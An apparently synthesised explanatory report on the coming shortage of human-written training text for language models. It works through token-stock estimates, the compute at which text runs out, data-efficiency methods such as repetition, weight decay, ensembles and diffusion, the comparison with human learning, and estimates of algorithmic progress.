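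Token counts are also less comparable than they look. Motif 3's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, and its 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers in *Motif 3*. Epoch AI says that language datasets are growing 3.7-fold a year, faster than the 2.4-fold a year in the forecast, but its table appears to mix words with tokens. For example, it lists DBRX at 9 trillion, while the developer, Databricks, reported 12 trillion tokens, which is about 9 trillion words.

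A larger problem is that the developers with the biggest budgets don't publish their numbers. The Epoch AI table has no figure for any Claude or Gemini model, any xAI model after Grok-1, or any OpenAI flagship after GPT-4, and the GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate. So the comparison is missing at least four leading American developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI), which are the most likely to reach the limit first.

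One model in the table, gpt-oss-120b, may have used far more data. OpenAI released this open model in August 2025, and the table lists its training data at 150 trillion tokens. That figure is probably an estimate based on compute, because dividing the table's compute figure by six times the 5.1 billion parameters that the model uses for each token gives about 160 trillion. If the estimate is roughly right, OpenAI trained a fairly small model on half as many tokens as the effective stock contains, though many of them may have been repeats or text that other models wrote.

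### The compute at which text runs out

How soon developers reach the limit depends on how they divide compute between model size and text. At the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with 300 trillion tokens would train a model with 15 trillion parameters, and the formula C ≈ 6ND gives

C = 6 × (15 × 10^12) × (300 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^28 operations.

Villalobos and colleagues give 5 × 10^28, almost twice as much. The difference arises because their projection has an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, not 300 trillion, when demand meets supply. Compute grows with the square of the text, so a third more text allows nearly 1.8 times the compute, or 4.8 × 10^28. Part of the extra 100 trillion tokens may come from growth of the web up to 2028, which the authors estimate at between 0 and 10 per cent a year.

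How soon developers run out of text depends partly on how fast training compute grows. The largest known training run as of mid-2025 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Overtraining makes developers run out sooner, because a developer that uses five times as many tokens per parameter exhausts the same text with a fifth of the compute.

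| Effective stock (tokens) | Tokens per parameter | Compute at the limit (operations) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 20 | 3 × 10^27 | summer 2026 |
| 300 trillion | 20 | 2.7 × 10^28 | end of 2027 |
| 400 trillion | 20 | 4.8 × 10^28 | spring 2028 |
| 1,000 trillion | 20 | 3 × 10^29 | mid-2029 |
| 300 trillion | 100 (5-fold overtraining) | 5.4 × 10^27 | end of 2026 |
| 300 trillion | 2,000 (100-fold overtraining) | 2.7 × 10^26 | early 2025 |

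The dates are within about a year of those of Villalobos and colleagues, who give 2028 for compute-optimal training, 2027 for fivefold overtraining and 2025 for hundredfold. The published interval for the size of the stock spans a factor of ten, but compute grows so fast that the limit moves by only three years from one end to the other. Overtraining can shift it by about as much.

The dates are probably somewhat early. Total training compute includes reinforcement learning, which needs little or no web text, so only part of that compute goes to pretraining. Processing a repeated token also takes as much compute as processing a new one, so a developer would need more compute than the table gives to get 300 trillion tokens' worth of learning.

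In practice, developers overtrain heavily. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage. That is about 850 tokens per parameter, or 42 times the compute-optimal ratio. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 3 model of April 2024 was trained at about ten times the compute-optimal ratio. They also found that the most profitable ratio for a developer could be anywhere from 1 to 100 times the compute-optimal one, depending on how demand responds to price and quality.

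The ratio of tokens to parameters is harder to define for a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. Its 33 trillion training tokens come to 21 per parameter if all parameters are counted, or about 670 if only those in use are counted. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, which puts the run at about 10^25 operations, a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

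A developer with Grok 4's compute, fifty times DeepSeek's, would need about seven times the text to keep DeepSeek's ratio. That is some 240 trillion tokens, most of the effective stock. Developers with the largest budgets may therefore already be unable to overtrain their biggest models this much. They would have to build larger models instead, which cost more to serve. If so, the shortage would raise costs before it had much effect on what the models can do.

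### Training larger models on the same text

A developer that has used all the text can still improve results by training a larger model on the same text, which is called undertraining. Villalobos and colleagues calculated the limit of this gain by fixing the text at 300 trillion tokens in the scaling law and letting the model grow. The improvement levelled off at about what a further hundredfold increase in compute would have brought if there had been enough text.

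The hundredfold figure follows from the form of the scaling law. At the compute-optimal point, the penalty for limited model size and the penalty for limited text are about equal. A larger model reduces only the first, so it can at best halve their sum. With unlimited text, the sum falls roughly as C^(−0.15), where C is compute, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times as much compute. In the invented example in the first section, the figure was 64 times.

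The group estimates that getting this gain through undertraining takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute, most of which improves the model very little. It also estimates that undertraining could keep models improving for three to six years, at a falling rate. A developer that reached the limit in 2028 would therefore still see progress from pretraining into the early 2030s. The calculation holds the training method fixed, so it leaves out any gain in data efficiency.

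### Text that developers cannot or may not use

A website's owner can ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away, usually in a file called robots.txt, while still letting Google's search crawler in. The site's pages then stay in Google's index and are counted in the 510 trillion tokens, but developers that respect the request can't take new copies. Villalobos and colleagues don't subtract these pages from their estimate. Copyright law restricts the stock further. The New York Times sued OpenAI over the use of its articles in 2023, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

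Such restrictions would have to be very broad to change the date much. If developers lost half of the effective stock, they would reach the limit at a quarter of the compute, but with compute growing fivefold a year, that is only about ten months earlier. Restrictions could affect the quality of the data more, since the publishers of news and books, who have the most to protect, also hold some of the best-edited text. They also favour established developers, who may still have copies made before the blocks.

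Developers can buy some text that isn't freely available. When the 2024 forecast appeared, PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were racing to secure more data. DeepSeek says in the model card for V4 that it pretrained the model on licensed data as well as public pages. Dutch publishers have supplied news text to GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, according to Silicon Canals. Any one deal provides little text compared with the web. For example, Educating Silicon estimates that downloading all US federal court documents would yield 2.7 trillion tokens and cost about $1 billion at the official price per page.

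Paying people to write is slower still. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying for new text makes sense for a few thousand expert solutions to hard problems, but not for general pretraining.

The largest unused source of text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps such as WhatsApp hold about the same amount. Using both would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would gravely violate users' privacy, and no single company has access to all of the text. Much of it would also be of little use for training, because the average WhatsApp message is under six words long.

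Companies hold internal reports, failed attempts and corrections that the public web lacks, and Educating Silicon estimates that there is about 25 times as much private code as public code. This text would help more by filling gaps in coverage than by adding quantity, so a developer might pay well for a small amount of it even with plenty of web text left.

Images and video are plentiful, but it is unclear how much text they can replace. Villalobos and colleagues value an image, or a second of video, at about 30 tokens. They chose this figure as a compromise between an estimate that an image holds at least three tokens' worth of information and the practice of encoding each image in hundreds of tokens. They estimate that there are 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, but their inputs for video give about 4,000 trillion, so the video total could be three times as high.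 They also note, though, that speech may be most of what is useful in a video, and all the speech on YouTube comes to only 7 trillion tokens in the table above.

Video data is also useful to a language model only if training on it improves the model's language or reasoning. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) claims that training on images and text together from the start improved the model's performance on both. This is the developer's claim about its own method, and it does not establish how many text tokens an image can replace.

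New human writing is becoming harder to find on the web. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues compare this with all the high-quality text in Common Crawl. Most of those words stay in private conversations, but some end up on public pages, where a crawler can't reliably tell who wrote them. DeepSeek filtered mass-produced and templated pages out of V4's training data because it feared they would degrade the model. Such filters miss some machine-written pages and discard some human ones, so the web can keep growing without adding much human text that developers can identify and use.

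## How much more can models learn from the same text?

A developer that can't get more text can still try to make its models learn more from the text it has. The simplest way is to train on it several times, and the estimate of 300 trillion tokens for the effective stock of text already assumes this. Since 2023, researchers have found methods that improve on simple repetition. Most of these reduce the text needed by using more compute, and the experiments behind them were run with at most one ten-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

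### Repeating the text

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Until 2023 most developers trained large language models for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against repeating text at all. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) to measure how much a model learns from repeated tokens. They trained one of their largest models, with 8.7 billion parameters, for one epoch on 178 billion tokens, and another of the same size for four epochs on 44 billion. The second model had only a quarter as much different text, but its loss on unseen text was just 0.5 per cent higher.

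To describe such results, they adjusted the scaling law. Suppose a developer has U distinct tokens and repeats them R times after the first pass, so that four passes mean R = 3. The text is then worth

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens, and D′ takes the place of D in the formula for the loss. The 15 comes from the fit. Each pass is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before it, so the total approaches a ceiling of 16 times the original text.

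| Passes | Worth, in copies of fresh text | Worth of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |
| unlimited | 16 | 0 |

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual summary that training for about four passes over the same text loses almost no performance, useful gains continue to about 16 passes, and they end at about 40. Under this formula, the fivefold cap in the estimate of the effective stock corresponds to between five and six passes.

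A repeated token takes as much compute as a new one. Four passes over the same text waste very little of that compute, but 40 passes give only the benefit of 15 passes' worth of new text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that extra parameters lose their value even faster than extra passes, so they recommend using most of any additional compute for more passes. In a test with 25 billion distinct tokens, a model 27 per cent smaller than the ordinary scaling law prescribes, trained for longer, reached a lower loss with the same compute.

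"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" found that replacing up to half of the training text with Python code didn't hurt performance on language tasks. Using that much code would double the supply of training data, but the method doesn't scale because there is far less public code than web text.

The formula wrongly assumes that repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice, too much repetition makes a model *overfit*, meaning that it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. In some runs with 44 passes, the loss rose midway through training and ended much higher than the formula predicted. But overfitting depends on the training method, so the ceiling of 16 may come from the methods used in 2023 rather than from the text.

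### Training as if compute were free

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how good a model can get from a fixed amount of text when compute is unlimited. The researchers trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. The compute-optimal size for that amount of text is about 10 million parameters.

With standard methods, these models overfitted. Loss fell at first, then rose with more passes over the data. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, even after the researchers chose the best number of passes for each size. The lowest loss they could reach this way was 3.75.

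The first remedy was stronger *weight decay*. At every training step, weight decay shrinks each parameter slightly towards zero. A parameter then stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, which discourages the model from memorising single documents. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1. For the two largest models, Kim and colleagues found that the best value was 3.2, about 30 times the standard. With this change larger models were always better, and the losses of the four sizes fitted the curve

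L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the second term disappears, so 3.43 is the loss that a model of unlimited size would reach. This limit is the *asymptote* of the method. Comparing methods at a fixed compute budget would favour the cheap ones, so the researchers compared asymptotes instead.

An *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of several models, did better still. Each model trained on the same 200 million tokens, but with a different random starting point and a different order of text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. This may be because each model learns only some of the usable patterns in the text, and which ones it learns depends on chance. Ensembles worked best when each model made twice as many passes over the text as a lone model would, with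 half the weight decay, and so overfitted a little. The estimated loss is 3.17 if both the number of models and their size grow without limit.

To turn a lower loss into a saving of text, one asks how much more text the standard method would need to match it. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to each method's results. The curves level off at a loss of about 1.9 and have exponents of about 0.235. At 200 million tokens the standard method is therefore 1.85 above the floor, and the best method is 1.27 above it. To close that gap with text alone, the standard method would need

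(1.85 / 1.27)^(1/0.235) ≈ 5

times as much. The paper's more exact figure is 5.17. The small exponent explains why a modest fall in loss counts as such a large saving: under the standard method, even a small improvement takes a great deal of extra text. Since the standard method already repeats its text as often as helps, the saving comes on top of repetition.

The 5.17 is the limit of a curve fitted to the limits of other curves, and no actual model reached it. The savings of real models were smaller. Their compute can be worked out from C = 6ND, counting every pass and assuming that the ensemble followed the rule of doubling the passes:

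| Method, on 200 million tokens | Saving of text | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 times | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| One model of unlimited size | 2.29 times | unlimited |
| Five models, 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size | 5.17 times | unlimited |

Raising the saving from 2.09 to 3.75 thus took ten times the compute. A compute-optimal run on the same text, with 10 million parameters and a single pass, would take about 1.2 × 10^16 operations, so the ensemble used about 11,000 times as much. But that run would end at a far higher loss, and much of the ensemble's extra compute goes toward the ordinary benefits of a larger model and repeated passes over the text.

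A leading developer would need far more compute to use this method. With the same seven parameters per token, 16 passes and five models, training on the web's 100 trillion or so usable tokens would take about 3 × 10^31 operations, nearly 70,000 times as many as Grok 4's training. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, an increase that large would take about seven years. Developers could adopt a version that uses less compute sooner, but it would save less text.

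An ensemble also takes more computation to use, because every member has to process every question. *Distillation* avoids this by training a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one. Kim and colleagues had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The student kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage. A student of a single 300-million-parameter model also beat its teacher, although the two were the same size. Neither student needed any new human text. But somebody still has to train the teachers first, so distillation saves computation only when the final model is used.

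The lower losses came with better performance on tests. On three sets of simple science and common-sense questions, the best ensemble scored 9 per cent better on average than the best model trained by the standard method. In another test the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, an existing model from Meta, further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight that used 4 billion tokens slightly outscored a single model trained on the full 73 billion, a reduction in data that the researchers put at 17.5 times. That figure probably overstates the method's benefit, because using smaller batches alone improved the score on 4 billion tokens by about four points, and the researchers did not make the same change for the model trained on 73 billion.

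Others have since claimed larger data savings in pretraining. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that ten models of 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on 100 million tokens, matched an ordinary model trained on 1 billion tokens. Q Labs measured this tenfold saving itself, against its own baseline, so the result doesn't show that its method is twice as good as Kim and colleagues'.

It is unclear whether the savings would hold at full scale. The curves that Kim and colleagues fitted for their different methods have nearly the same exponent and floor, which implies a constant saving at any amount of text. But they tried at most 1.6 billion tokens, and 100 trillion is more than 60,000 times that.

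### Hiding part of the text

Another way to get more from repeated text is to change the prediction task on each pass. An ordinary language model gets exactly the same task every time it trains on a document. When a *diffusion language model* trains on a document, the training program hides a random share of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the visible ones on both sides. The program hides different tokens on the next pass, so the model has new predictions to learn from the same text.

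This makes diffusion models poor at learning from a single pass over a text but good at learning from many. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* that, for one pass at equal compute, the optimal amount of training text for a diffusion model is two to five times that for an ordinary model. For repeated text, they fitted a curve to more than 21,000 training runs. Loss falls with repetition but eventually rises, and the rise comes after more passes when there is more text or the model is smaller. Their curve predicts that a model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over 1 trillion tokens before its loss rises.

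That many passes would take about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, 1,100 times the compute of a single pass. A leading developer could train on this scale, since Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much compute. But the figure of 1,100 passes is an extrapolation, and it estimates when the model would start to get worse, not how much it would learn from the later passes.

Ni's team had earlier reported that diffusion models overtake ordinary ones when both train repeatedly on the same limited text. The main objection is that the ordinary models in such comparisons used the usual weak weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens. These are their results for models of 257 million parameters:

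| Weight decay | Loss, ordinary model | Loss, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Diffusion models do clearly better with the usual weight decay, but their lead disappears when weight decay is strong. A diffusion model's measured loss can be higher than its true loss but not lower, so the last two figures are effectively tied. Results at the two other sizes tested were also about even. Most of the reported advantage therefore seems to come from ordinary models overfitting because they weren't tuned for repeated text.

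Xu and colleagues then applied the useful part of diffusion to ordinary models by training them to predict the next token both from the original text and from a copy with some tokens hidden. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that adding the method to strong weight decay is worth about 1.3 times as much text. It roughly doubles the compute of each training step because the model processes both copies.

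Hiding tokens helped much less once weight decay was strong, since both methods prevent the same overfitting. So one can't multiply the savings from separate papers to get a total.

The same experiments cast doubt on the usual scaling law for scarce text. In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, the penalty for limited text is the same for large and small models. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes on between 100 million and 400 million tokens and found that cutting the text hurt the larger models more, which means that increasing a model's size helps less when text is scarce. They propose a formula in which the penalties for limited text and limited model size interact, and it fits their own results and those of Kim and colleagues better. If the interaction also holds for much larger models, Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of three to six years of progress from undertraining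 is too high, because it uses the older formula.

### When only some of the text is scarce

In all these experiments, the whole training set was scarce. Developers more often have plenty of ordinary web text but too little of a more valuable kind, such as mathematics or text in a small language. Sedova and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied this case in more than 2,000 training runs on models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. They mixed a limited source, for example 50 million tokens of German, with as much fresh English text as the run required.

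The number of times the model sees the scarce text is

r = h × D / S

where D is the total number of training tokens, h the share of them that comes from the scarce source, and S the size of that source. A model of 101 million parameters trained on about 10 billion tokens did best with 9.5 per cent German. It therefore saw the same 50 million tokens about 19 times, far more than the four passes that developers often treat as the limit. Across their settings the best number rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. The fresh English text kept the model from memorising the German. Larger models overfitted sooner, but they still reached a lower loss before they did.

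Developers can also accept lower-quality text. Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages by quality and trained models on narrow and broad selections of them. After 30 billion tokens of training, the model trained on the best 10 per cent of pages had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the model trained on the best 1 per cent, which was trained on the same pages too many times.

These results suggest that developers can reuse books, mathematics and other small, valuable sources many times. This helps less with a general shortage, because the method needs a steady supply of fresh text to mix in. If ordinary web text also runs out, developers would have to repeat all their data.

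### Practice without language

Some researchers have tried to reduce the amount of text a model needs by first training it on sequences that a simple program can generate without limit, a method called *pre-pretraining*. One kind of sequence consists of brackets that have to close correctly. Another records the changes in a grid of cells, each of which updates according to its neighbours under a hidden rule. They hope the model learns to keep track of long-range structure before it sees any language, and then needs less text to learn the language. Earlier papers reported up to 8.6 per cent lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss.

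Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, found that the benefit of pre-pretraining mostly disappears in a fair comparison. They first reproduced a gain of 5.4 per cent with the grids. Then they changed the random starting values of the model's token representations. Both models improved, but the one without pre-pretraining improved more and caught up.

They also found that, for the same total compute, pre-pretraining never gave a lower loss than training only on ordinary text. This held even with only 100 million tokens of text, where the alternative was to train on the same text repeatedly, and for a model of 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. When pre-pretraining was given additional compute, it helped at 50 million and 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by 1 billion. The models forgot most of what they had learned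 from the brackets and grids once training on language began.

A leading developer has thousands of times more text than the amount at which the gain disappeared. Pre-pretraining in this form therefore probably won't ease the data shortage, although Stern and colleagues leave open that such material could help if developers used it differently.

### The scale of the evidence

None of these experiments comes close to the scale at which the shortage would matter.

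| Source | Method | Largest model (parameters) | Most distinct text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | repetition | 8.7 billion | 178 billion |
| Ni and colleagues | diffusion | 11 billion | 260 billion, in one pass |
| Kim and colleagues | weight decay, ensembles | 1.4 billion, five together | 1.6 billion |
| Q Labs | ensembles | 1.8 billion, ten together | 100 million |
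| Xu and colleagues | hidden tokens | 1.4 billion | 400 million |
| Sedova and colleagues | mixtures | 805 million | 2.5 billion, scarce source only |
| Stern and colleagues | pre-pretraining | 881 million | 50 billion |

Qwen3, by comparison, trained on 36 trillion tokens. The results on modest repetition are the most reliable, because they come from the larger experiments and require the least extrapolation. The savings of fivefold or more come from some of the smallest experiments. They may not hold at larger scales, since the gains from pre-pretraining looked real at 100 million tokens but were gone at 1 billion. A developer may have tested these methods at a larger scale without publishing the results.

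### The comparison with human learning

The experiments suggest that models can learn as much in pretraining from as little as about a tenth of the text. Many people suspect that far larger savings are possible, because humans learn language from so many fewer words. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in June 2026 in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Qwen3 trained on 180,000 tokens for every word a person takes in by adulthood, and the ratio reaches a million at the top of Patel's range. He thinks that developers have made little progress in closing this gap, and that models have improved mainly because their training data has improved.

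Patel rejects the common reply that evolution did our pretraining for us, because the genome is too small to hold it. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, though its 3 billion letters would fit in less than one, and a leading model takes up terabytes. Evolution can't have stored a model's worth of knowledge there, but it could have stored a good learning method and drives, such as curiosity, that direct learning to useful things. If so, people do learn more efficiently than models, and closing the gap means finding something comparable for machines.

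*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues in more detail that the comparison is unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, motion and other people. The essay describes an experiment in which researchers hid the visual cues in a simple video game, so that, for example, a ladder no longer looked like a ladder. People then took over 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under 2. People learn a new game quickly partly because they already know most of what is in it.

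A child also takes in more than words. By the essay's estimate, a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the largest open text collections contain. But people born blind, or who are both deaf and blind, miss most of this information and are no less intelligent. Patel makes this point, as does the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in a comment on the essay. The objection is strong, so the volume of sensory data probably explains little of the difference.

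Another reply is that the brain is bigger. It has 100 trillion synapses or more, while Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models need less text to reach a given loss, but Patel calculates from the scaling law that even unlimited size would reduce the text needed only about tenfold. Unlimited size would remove the size penalty, so the text penalty could double without raising the loss. With an exponent of one third, the text penalty doubles when the text falls to an eighth. The interaction that Xu and colleagues found would make the saving even smaller.

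Readers of Patel's essay objected that loss is the wrong measure, because people are worse than language models at predicting the next token and would therefore count as the poorer learners. One reader suggested that a fairer test is how quickly a trained model learns something new from material in its prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Models do well on this test. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a leading model can often use a new notation after one example, or an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its manual once.

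In-context learning shows that a trained model can learn from very little data. But this ability comes from pretraining on trillions of tokens, so it doesn't reduce the amount of text a developer needs. The model also doesn't retain what it learns beyond the prompt, because its parameters don't change. Patel notes that developers still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples when they want a model to gain lasting new skills, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without needing a hundred professors to teach them.

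The essay concludes that familiar methods can close most of the gap, though they usually require more compute. These methods include larger models, repeated practice on stored experience, and learning inside a simulation the model has built. The findings on ensembles and weight decay fit this view. One of the essay's examples, that pre-pretraining on grids saves both text and compute, has not held up.

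Byrnes argues that no existing general learning algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, as a teenager can, even after the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books. If one could, that would have been a much easier way to build a self-driving car. The essay's author agrees that some ideas are missing, but gives about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is still hundreds of times more than the teenager's 30 hours.

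## How fast has software cut the compute needed for training?

*Software progress* is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability. It includes improvements to the architecture, the training method, the data and anything else a developer can change apart from the compute itself. Most researchers who have measured it find that the compute needed falls several-fold a year, but their central estimates range from about 2-fold to 60-fold. These rates measure savings in compute, not text, though people cite them to argue that better algorithms will make up for the data shortage.

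### Reading a gain off two curves

Suppose a researcher trains models of several sizes with an old method and plots each model's loss against its training compute. The points form a downward-sloping curve. She does the same with a new method and gets a lower curve. She then picks a loss and reads off how much compute each method needs to reach it. If the old method needs 8 × 10^20 operations and the new one needs 2 × 10^20, the new method's *compute efficiency gain* is 4. She could also use a test score instead of the loss.

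If the compute axis is logarithmic, a fourfold gain is the same horizontal distance everywhere on the chart. Most published rates assume that the two curves are parallel, so one number describes the gain at every scale. If the new curve is steeper, the curves move apart and larger models gain more.

Nobody has retrained the models of the past decade at many sizes, so most estimates rely on published models from different developers. In a 2026 essay, Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives a simple example. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. OpenAI's other non-reasoning models show roughly how much more compute that improvement would have required without better software. By this comparison, better software cut the compute needed by a factor of two to five each year.

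### Tracking the cheapest model at a fixed capability

With more models, one can fix a level of capability and track the least training compute needed to reach it over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this for models released from 2023 to 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages several tests. For each level of the index, it keeps only the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute.

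The median of these slopes is a 16-fold fall each year. The average, with the levels weighted by the author's judgement, is about 60-fold. MIRI's overall expectation for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. These figures describe "catch-up" progress, or how fast developers can reproduce an existing capability. Reproducing a capability is easier than reaching it first, partly because a later developer can train on an existing model's output.

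Each line passes through only a handful of models, so chance has a large effect. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold a year (5^12), which is obviously not the rate of software progress. The compute estimates for some models, such as Grok, are also weak. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author replied that levels without those models still showed compute falling 16- to 26-fold a year.

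The estimated pace also depends on the performance threshold chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image recognition, found that the estimate could vary about tenfold between an easy threshold and a hard one. An early method might need enormous compute to reach a hard threshold, so nearly all the improvement at that threshold appears to come from better software.

### Fitting a statistical model

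The other approach fits one formula to all the models. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that this in effect averages over thresholds, but that it needs a lot of good data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

The best-known estimate of this kind is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They added two factors to the scaling law:

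L = E + A/(N × q_N)^α + B/(D × q_D)^β

Here q_N is how efficiently a model uses its parameters, and q_D is how efficiently it uses its text. Both grow by a constant percentage each year. A model with q_D = 2 learns as much from its text as a model of the reference year would from twice as much text. The researchers estimated from language models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. This became the standard figure, but with updated data its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5- to 64-fold a year.

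Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with capability. They used the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, though on a different scale, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much additional compute contributes, and b measures the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The four models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe, so their software is the same. On average, k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year.

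Raising capability by 0.297 through compute alone would require the natural logarithm of compute to rise by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, so compute would have to grow by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6. Software therefore cut the compute needed about sixfold a year. The result is sensitive to k because k is in the exponent. Estimates from the first two Llama generations are fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1, with a k of only 0.12, gives about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, and their full range is 1- to 50-fold.

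| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | scaling law with a time trend | about 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | capability index and Llama models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (range) |
| MIRI (2025) | cheapest model at each level | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, around a guess of 20) |
| Anson Ho's best guess (2026) | judgement on all the evidence | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

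Ho's best guess covers all training, including the stages after pretraining, and he says his guess might change from day to day. He is confident only that the rate is several-fold a year, because very different methods all produce figures in that range. The rows of the table measure different things, so the rise from 3- to 60-fold doesn't show that software progress has accelerated. The first row measures loss in pretraining, while the MIRI row measures test scores and includes models that imitate larger ones and models trained to reason.

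### Laboratories differ in the quality of their software

The formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives every laboratory the same software in any one year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can't be right, and that the error may be large. A simplified version of his argument keeps only the penalty for limited text. With t for the year and ε for how much better a laboratory's software is than the average for that year,

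ln L = constant − β ln D − gt − βε

Each year, software lowers the logarithm of the loss by g. Raising ln D by g/β, where D is the amount of training text, would lower it equally, so g/β is the rate of progress. Nobody outside a laboratory can observe ε, so researchers leave it out when they fit the formula. This can bias the result because ε is probably related to D, since laboratories consider their own software when they choose how much text to use.

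A laboratory with excellent software may release the best model without using much text, while its rivals compensate with larger datasets. The sample of models then includes good ones trained on little text and mediocre ones trained on a lot, so text appears to hardly help, which makes the estimate of β too low and g/β too high. The bias could also go the other way if the laboratories with the best software have the largest datasets, because the fit would then attribute some of the software's effect to text and underestimate progress.

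Whitfill's evidence that progress is overstated is that estimates of β disagree. Experiments that hold the method fixed put it at about 0.37, whereas the 2024 fit gives about 0.04. Ten times as much text removes 57 per cent of the text penalty at the higher value but only 9 per cent at the lower, so in the 2024 fit the passage of time has to account for the difference. If this discrepancy is taken at face value, the rate g/β is about nine times too high. Because g/β is a logarithmic growth rate, dividing it by nine would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years.

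Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. He also ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, with true progress set at 45 per cent a year. The method gave an estimate of 93 per cent when the correlation between software quality and dataset size was −0.5, and 16.5 per cent when it was +0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ. Ho, who led the 2024 paper, has called the criticism potentially devastating. Whitfill and two colleagues nevertheless later estimated progress at threefold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of twofold to 40-fold.

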